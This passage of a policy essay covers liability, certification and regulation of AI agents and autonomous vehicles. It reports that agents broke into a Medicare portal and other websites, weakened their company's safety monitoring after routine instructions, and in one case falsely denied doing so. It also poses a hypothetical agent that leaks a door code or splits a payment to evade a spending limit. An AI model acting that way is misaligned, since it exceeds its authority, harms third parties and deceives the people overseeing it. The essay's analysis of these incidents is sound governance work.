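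The announcement goes further than the review, which recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome such a duty. But a deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident. Under a three-day deadline, Services Australia would have heard on day 57 instead of day 83, but the 54 days before discovery would have been no shorter. Developers can shorten that period only by monitoring their agents as they act. In the autumn, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of old data, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

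California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but it defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the owner of a breached website could easily never be told.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already applies this idea to companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. The offence would avoid the problem of intent, which Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, probably had in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

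A developer needs an accepted standard for reasonable steps to know beforehand whether it has done enough, but it may then treat certification against that standard as its whole defence. The Australian Computer Society has also asked where the government will find enough people capable of testing these models and investigating incidents.

### What an instruction authorises

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had authorised the question but not the break-in. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

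Under the law on human agents, an employee has implied authority to take the steps that a task reasonably requires, judged by how a reasonable person in that job would understand the employer's wishes. A night guard whose manager asks for a quieter building has no permission to disconnect the alarm. By this test, the AI agents' decisions were unauthorised. The test works for people partly because they can usually tell what an employer would object to, and because they risk their jobs if they guess wrong. A company that uses an AI agent has to supply both the knowledge and the restraint. It can do this by forbidding some actions, such as changing the monitoring, entering a system that is closed to the public, or deleting data, unless a named person has approved them.

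The false denial also affects what counts as evidence. If an agent's own report can be wrong, investigators need logs that the agent cannot edit.

A user's instruction, however clear, also cannot authorise an agent to enter the closed areof a website, because only the website's owner can decide who may enter them. OpenAI could not have authorised access to the Medicare portal. The point is more contentious for ordinary shopping. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon with customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. That seems fair when the agent does only what the customer could do by hand, but a shop also has reason to want to know whether it is dealing with a person or with software that may send thousands of requests.

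### What stands in for certification

Companies can follow several frameworks and standards for agents, but none of the four below is a general legal condition for releasing one.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The authority advises them to choose suitable tasks, limit each agent's tools and data, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends dividing duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and setting outside suppliers' duties by contract. In the boiler case, a company that followed this advice would probably have required approval for a £2,400 order. But there is no certificate that a company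 would lose by ignoring the advice.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and security research. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a demonstration project. The paper covers how an organisation can identify an agent, prove its authority for a particular action, connect that action to a person, and keep a record that nobody can later alter. It concentrates on agents inside companies' own systems. An unknown agent arriving from outside, as in Australia, is a harder problem because the organisation that needs the information does not control the agent.

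ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. An independent certification body audits these and issues a certificate, which covers only the activities the organisation has chosen to include. Management must assign roles and authority, and the organisation must log events at least while an AI system is in use. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate, yet its agents later broke into other organisations' websites, as Information Age notes. Auditors assess whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. They do not approve the behaviour of any particular agent, so the break-ins do not show that the auditors did poor work.

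AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to certifying an agent. Independent auditors examine the product and its provider's controls. The certificate lasts a year, but technical tests are repeated at least every quarter because agents change so often. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for agents, so claims give it a reason to want realistic tests. But it also earns more if more products qualify, and no public authority checks how it weighs these two interests.

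| Scheme | Object of the certificate | Who issues it | Responsible people | Permissions | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | None | Nobody | Duties for managers, technical teams and users | Only the tools and data the task needs | Recommended, with continuous monitoring |
| NIST's agent work | None | Nobody | Methods for connecting an action to a person, under study | Methods for proving authority, under study | Tamper-proof records, under study |
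| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management process | An independent certification body | Management must assign roles | No specific limits for agents | Required at least during use |
| AIUC-1 | An agent product and the controls around it | An independent auditor | The company must assign accountability | Limits on the agent's access and tools | Required |

A buyer who sees the word "certified" could easily confuse the last two. If the start-up in the boiler case holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the letting agency knows that someone there is in charge of AI risks, but not whether the agent will give away a door code. An AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence on that point, but the letting agency can still undo the tested arrangement by connecting the agent to a bank account with no limit.

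### Agent identity and records of delegated authority

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agent. These would bind an agent's identity to a person or company that answers for it, attach certificates about its behaviour, provide a channel for reporting incidents, and allow some actions to be reversed. If OpenAI's agent had carried an identifier in June, Services Australia could have traced any suspicious activity it noticed to the company the same day.

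*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on proof of authority. It extends the protocols that already let a person log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A website can check all three before it acts on a request. For the boiler, the third credential might contain the following.

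| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Authority from | The office manager, for the letting agency |
| Agent | The start-up's repair agent |
| Task | Repair the boiler in flat 4 |
| Allowed | Contact any of three approved plumbers and give them the address |
| Not allowed | Share the door code |
| Spending | Up to £300 per payment |
| Expires | Friday at 18:00 |

After a dispute, this record would show whether the manager had authorised an action or the agent had exceeded its authority. But one of the approved plumbers could offer a new boiler in instalments, and the agent could pay for it in

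2,400 ÷ 300 = 8

payments without breaking the spending rule. The manager meant £300 in total. Burton and colleagues' semantic gap, between what people intend and what they manage to specify, reappears here in the permissions. South and colleagues would have software help translate ordinary language into precise rules, which saves effort but can introduce mistakes of its own.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, applies a similar idea to purchases. The user signs a digital "mandate" describing what the agent may buy, and the merchant and the bank can check it. This approach suits payments because amounts, sellers and dates are easy to state. A request to research medical spending is much harder to turn into a list of permitted actions.

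Another objection is that criminals will not label their agents honestly, so a website that trusts labels may be worse off than one that treats every visitor with suspicion. Websites could, however, refuse unlabelled agents. Identifiers that lead back to a person also let companies track that person across the web. Binding the agent to a company, with the user's name available only to a court or an investigator, would reduce this risk. An agent may also pass part of its task to a second agent, which passes part to a third. Unless each transfer can only narrow the permissions, the last agent may have powers that the user never meant to give.

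### Proposals on liability

A record of authority helps settle disputes between the user, the deployer and the builder. It is much less help to an injured outsider, such as a tenant, whose loss is the same whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the law of agency and the economics of delegation to compare AI agents with human ones. Employers control human agents by paying them for good results, watching them and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods may not work well on software that acts very quickly, makes decisions people cannot interpret, and does not respond to pay or punishment as people do. He therefore recommends making agents more visible to outsiders and placing liability on the people and companies around them.

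*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even in the service of a lawful goal. The law would give agents duties but not the rights of a person. Under this proposal, the Medicare agent would have had to stop at the closed part of the site and report that it could not find the figure. The proposal is attractive for clear cases such as breaking into a computer, but less so where lawyers disagree about what the law requires, because the developer's interpretation would in effect bind everyone who uses its agents. It also doesn't settle who pays for any harm, since an agent with a legal duty has no money.

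Another option is to make the organisation that deploys an agent pay for the agent's wrongs, as an employer pays for an employee's. The victim could then sue that organisation, usually without tracing the fault through the supply chain. Developers would object only mildly, but a small letting agency could fairly complain that it cannot inspect the model or stop the developer from changing it overnight. The arrangement would be fairer if the agency could recover what it paid from the builder or developer whenever it had kept to their recommended limits, and if no contract could remove that right.

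### Duties that remain unassigned

In December 2026, several duties in the chain have no clear holder.

- Australia has not yet enacted a duty to detect what agents do during training, or a deadline for warning the owner of a system that one has breached.
- No general rule obliges an agent to identify itself to the websites it visits. An owner who finds damage may have no way to learn whose agent caused it.
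- When a developer updates a model, contracts decide whether it, the builder or the deployer must retest the agents that run on it. If the contracts do not mention the subject, each company can assume that another has done the work.
- When one agent passes work to another, no settled rule determines whose instructions the second agent is following or who must be able to stop it.
- If an agent commits what would be a crime for a person, and nobody intended or foresaw it, there may be no offender. Australia's proposed offence would cover the developer, but the suggested wording does not mention a builder or deployer that gave the agent dangerous tools.
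- A third party who suffers only financial loss may have to prove negligence against companies whose logs they cannot see.
- It is uncertain which country's regulator is in charge. The Australian safeguards would apply to AI companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Parliament will have to decide whether a company operates there when its only presence is an agent, running on a computer abroad, that opens an Australian website.

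## Do fixed rules fail for unpredictable systems? The argument and the evidence

Anyone who writes binding rules for AI agents will hear that detailed, uniform rules cannot work for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. This claim is already common in aviation, medicine and transport. The argument for it has four steps.

1. A fixed rule works when its author can foresee the situations it will govern.
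2. Autonomous systems meet situations, and behave in ways, that no author foresaw.
3. Existing rules often presuppose a person in control.
4. One detailed rule for all systems will therefore leave some hazards uncovered and block some safe designs.

*Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) gives a historical version of the argument. A regulator in a field such as nuclear energy would ideally demand certainty, with every change tested under all conditions and no open questions about liability. Complex software made this impossible, so regulators settled for a threshold of acceptable risk and increasingly asked for safety cases. Smith's example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's blood. After about 56,000 incidents in the United States between 2005 and 2009, the FDA suggested that manufacturers validate their software and write safety cases. Newer pumps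 are starting to assess whether a dose is dangerous, which used to be a clinician's job.

### Uniform, prescriptive and static rules

People who criticise fixed rules may be objecting to any of three properties.

| Property | Meaning | A rule with this property | A rule without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every system gets the same rule | All self-driving cars must be as safe as a careful and competent driver | Robotaxis and motorway features have different standards |
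| Prescriptive | The rule fixes a feature, number or test | A person has at least ten seconds to take over | A person has enough time to take over safely |
| Static | The rule stays the same when new evidence arrives | Pilots' assumed response time, which goes back at least to 1968 | A limit that the authority must review every two years |

A rule can have one of these properties without the others. Britain's "careful and competent" standard is uniform but not prescriptive. The speed limit in UN Regulation 157 was prescriptive but not static, since the UN raised it within 18 months. The FAA's response time for pilots did harm mainly because nobody had checked it against ordinary airline crews. A response time measured with those crews would have been a much better rule, though still a prescriptive one.

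### How far each step holds

Step 1 is true of rules that prescribe correct behaviour, but much less so of rules that limit harm. A rule that delivery robots must stop for kneeling people helps only if its author thought of kneeling people, whereas a speed limit of 6 km/h reduces the harm from a collision whatever the robot fails to recognise. A moving robot's energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has a quarter as much at 6 km/h as at 12 km/h.

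On step 2, *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) argues that nobody can analyse the safety of an unmanned aircraft exhaustively, because the consequences of a failure depend on the situation. Aircraft rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by flying alone, one aircraft would need to fly for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without such a failure. The same is true of ordinary airliners, so their manufacturers estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate the combined risk. Smith doubts that breaking a system into parts will help as much when the system learns from data and works in open surroundings. But MCAS was conventional software and still surprised people, so the difference between learning systems and conventional ones is one of degree.

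Step 3 has the best support. Patchett and colleagues note that aviation rules assume a pilot on board who is in control and responsible, for instance when they require air users to "see and avoid" other aircraft. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) list pilots' abilities that nobody had to write down. A pilot will notice if a wing comes off, and may recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before. In one incident, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Licensing tests also assume a human candidate. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything, but software could store the whole rule book without being able to apply it.

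Yet Fisher and colleagues conclude that regulators need to be more precise and detailed. Goals alone can also fail. For example, a system told only to keep aircraft apart could do so by grounding them all, so the regulator would also have to specify how much traffic the system must handle. Step 3 is therefore a reason to rewrite old rules, sometimes making them longer.

Real cases support step 4 only in part, by showing that old rules can fit new machines badly. American standards required a windscreen and mirrors on the R2, Nuro's small delivery vehicle, which carries no people. The R2 therefore needed an exemption, which NHTSA granted in 2020 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Aircraft rules concentrate on keeping passengers aloft or landing them safely, but the safest design for a failing drone with nobody aboard may be one that crashes where it hurts no one. Rules can also leave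 hazards uncovered, as when Uber switched off its Volvo's emergency braking without breaking any federal rule. The rules predated the machine in all three cases, so these cases don't establish everything step 4 claims. A fixed rule written for driverless delivery vehicles would not require a windscreen.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

An authority could try to avoid detailed rules by letting autonomous cars drive and counting the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive for this to work.

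If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a company needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 2.996 ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r.

Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and it also underlies the estimate of 600 million miles for a British fleet. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives

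2.996 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Stronger claims need far more driving.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
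| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive the last mileage given for deaths. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it.

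These sums assume that the car stays the same. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, and every change in the cars' surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks. Each version covers 20 million miles, in which average human drivers would cause 0.22 deaths. A version twice as deadly as those drivers would have a

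e^(−0.44) = 0.65, or 65%,

chance of being replaced before it had killed anyone. Its record would look perfect.

Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence after it. How much they count depends on what the update changed, which is an engineering judgement that can't be made from the death count.

### What large fleets had shown by 2026

Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any fleet then in existence. Koopman later calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death at its rate of 50,000 paid rides a week. Waymo's fleet then grew much faster. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's simplest case.

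Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths. Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human figure of 1.09 includes every road death regardless of fault, so although few people would blame the Waymo, a fair comparison must either include such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers or exclude them for both.

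The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, that is about 3 instead of 58, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

Outside researchers have found something similar. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

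Fleet data can also reveal a bad update if the fleet is large. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 20 million miles would produce about 13 injury crashes. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 27, which the company would probably notice within the month. A new danger in one rare situation would be much harder to notice because the average would hardly change.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars had trouble in November 2026. Three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that such incursions kept happening despite corrective action. The department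 barred the company's cars from freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A fleet can therefore be far safer than people on average and still fail repeatedly at one task. The failure gives little support to step 2, since roadworks are foreseeable. A fixed test in which the car encounters a closed lane, repeated after each update, would address this hazard more directly than another hundred million miles of ordinary driving.

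### The case for fixed rules

An inspector with a stopwatch can check a ten-second rule, and a second inspector will usually get the same result. An authority judging a safety case needs people who understand software, statistics and human behaviour. A country with few such people may end up approving whatever a large manufacturer submits. Assessors may also accept an argument from a famous company that they would question from a newcomer.

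Fixed rules help small companies know what to build. Patchett and colleagues describe an impasse in which designers want clear guidelines before they build an unmanned aircraft, while regulators want to examine an aircraft before deciding how to certify it. Even a rough rule gives both sides somewhere to start. Topcu and colleagues warn that an onerous certification process can keep out small companies with good technology. A start-up can measure its robot's top speed in an afternoon, but it may have to hire consultants to write a safety case.

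A breach of a fixed rule is also easier to prove. If the rule requires ten seconds for a takeover and the car allows seven, the victim needs little more than the car's log, but if the rule requires "enough time", each side will hire experts. However, a fixed rule can also protect a careless company that has met the required number.

Companies can also design products to pass a known test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it, while the cars emitted far more on the road. Authorities can make this harder by varying the tests and checking products in normal use, but this removes some of the predictability that makes fixed rules attractive.

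### Research on types of regulation

Scholars of regulation distinguish two approaches that let a company choose its methods. Performance-based regulation sets an outcome that the authority can measure, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based regulation requires a company to analyse its own risks, to write a plan for controlling them and, in most cases, to follow it. Food producers, for example, have to identify the points in their process where contamination could occur and monitor them.

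Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that the best type of rule depends on what the authority knows and can measure. If companies are alike and a good method exists, the authority can prescribe that method. If it can measure the outcome, it can set a performance standard. Management-based regulation is most useful when companies differ and outcomes are hard to measure. That is the situation before a new driving system goes on sale, which supports asking for a safety case. The best type of rule can change as a product spreads. Once a fleet is driving 20 million miles a month, its injury crashes are easy to measure, and the authority could set a numerical ceiling on them.

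There is some evidence that management-based regulation works. Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in 14 states that required plans for preventing toxic pollution. Factories subject to these requirements reduced their toxic releases more than the others. But factories release chemicals all the time and can measure them, whereas a developer of an autonomous system may never see the rare failure that its plan should have prevented.

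New Zealand's experience with building rules was much worse. In the early 1990s it adopted a performance-based code that allowed new materials and methods, and let private certifiers approve buildings. Thousands of homes then leaked and rotted, and a 2009 estimate for the government put the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11 billion. Peter May (2003) traced the failure to weak accountability under the new code. Many of the builders and certifiers had gone out of business, so owners and local councils bore much of the cost. In 2017 Coglianese concluded that the case for performance-based regulation still rested largely on theory.

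### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct close to the fuel tanks. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as the independent adviser.

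Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated for the government, described the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) as a "lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open when it presented the work as complete. The ministry's project team did not examine the work properly, and QinetiQ supported it without adequate checks. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and missed the best chance to find the fault.

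Nancy Leveson (2011), an engineer at MIT, warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommends looking for ways it could be unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people prepare them badly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them and involve the people who operate the equipment. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2020) answer Leveson's worry by having authors record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and deal with each one. Richard Hawkins and colleagues (2013) applied both a safety case and a prescriptive standard to the software of an aircraft's wheel brakes, and concluded that the two complement each other. A prescriptive standard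 also depends on an argument that its tests are sufficient, but its authors seldom write that argument down.

The history of the Nimrod partly supports the defenders. Its dangerous features came from design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, all of which had passed earlier checks. The safety case did not create the fault, and it recorded who had accepted which risk, so Haddon-Cave could criticise individuals by name. But the method depends heavily on diligent authors and sceptical assessors, so it is a risky choice for an authority that has neither.

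### Mixed designs

Most workable schemes combine fixed rules with judgement. The simplest sets minimum requirements under a broader duty, as Regulation 157 does for takeover times. The minimum rules out the worst designs, but companies and officials may treat it as the target.

Fisher and colleagues divide a system's decisions into three layers.

| Layer | What it does | Example | How to check it |
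|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Adjusts continuously to the surroundings | An autopilot holds a drone level | Simulation and physical tests |
| Rules | Follows written rules in normal conditions | The drone gives way to another aircraft | Proof that a model of the software always obeys the rule |
| Principles | Decides what to do when no rule fits or obeying one would be dangerous | A failing drone crosses a forbidden boundary to avoid crashing into a town | Proof that the software has the right priorities, or difficult scenarios |

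The proofs often use model checking, in which a program explores every possible sequence of steps in a model of the system. The program either confirms that the model always obeys the rule or produces a sequence that breaks it. The result is only as good as the model and the wording of the rule.

This scheme keeps fixed rules for ordinary conduct and accepts that they will sometimes be inadequate. It suits software that represents its rules and priorities explicitly, unlike an end-to-end driving model. Fisher and colleagues deliberately leave legal responsibility aside, but their principles layer has consequences for it. A company that programs a drone to break a rule in an emergency has months to make that choice, while a pilot has seconds, so the company has less excuse for choosing badly.

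An authority can also reduce what it has to foresee by limiting the operational design domain. Rules for a motorway feature need not cover children playing in the road. California's order stopped Waymo's freeway service but let its service on city streets continue. But such limits cannot exclude every surprise, and the roadworks on Route 101 were inside the domain California had approved.

Approval in stages deals with a circular problem that Topcu and colleagues describe. Developers cannot deploy systems widely without assurance, and cannot complete the assurance without wide deployment. Suppose an authority lets a new robotaxi company drive 2 million miles in one city, and will allow it to expand if it has no more than two injury crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 per million miles, so they would have about 7.5. A fleet no better than those drivers would have about a 2% chance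 of passing, while one as good as Waymo's would have about 85%. Even if the cars were twice as deadly as the average American driver, the expected number of deaths during this stage would be

2 million × 2 × 1.09 ÷ 100 million = 0.04.

The limit of two crashes is prescriptive, but the authority could change it for the next stage. Kalra and Paddock call this general approach "planned adaptive regulation", in which the authority generates evidence through pilots, reviews it on a schedule and adjusts the requirements. They suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during the pilots. Sharing liability might encourage companies to take part, but it should not reduce what an injured pedestrian receives, since pedestrians never agreed to join.

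### Who judges what is safe enough

The people who write a prescriptive rule make most of this judgement themselves, while a goal-based rule leaves most of it to the applicant and the assessor. The UN's two regulations on automated driving illustrate the difference. Mixed designs divide the judgement between the rule-writers and the other two parties.

| Design | Who judges what is safe enough | Who should answer if the judgement is wrong |
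|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule alone | The authority | The authority, for a bad rule; the company, if it knew the rule was inadequate |
| Safety case alone | The company, subject to the assessor's acceptance | The company, and the assessor if its checks were careless |
| Fixed minimum under a goal | The authority for the minimum, the company for anything beyond it | The authority for the minimum; the company for failing to do more when its evidence required it |
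| Three layers | The authority for the written rules, the company for departures from them | The authority for a bad rule; the company for a bad departure |
| Limited domain | The authority for the boundary, the company for behaviour inside it | The authority for a boundary it had reason to think unsafe; the company for the system's conduct |
| Approval in stages | The authority at each stage, using the company's data | The company for its system and the honesty of its data; the authority for letting the fleet grow |

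The assessor is the easiest of these parties to overlook. The company has a product that can be withdrawn and usually has money to pay compensation, and the authority answers to a minister or parliament. A private assessor may have no assets and answer to no elected body, and it may be paid by the company whose argument it is judging. New Zealand's homeowners found that a certifier's approval was worth little once the certifier had closed. A scheme that relies on an assessor's judgement therefore needs to set requirements for the assessor in advance, including competence, independence and insurance that will still pay years after the approval.
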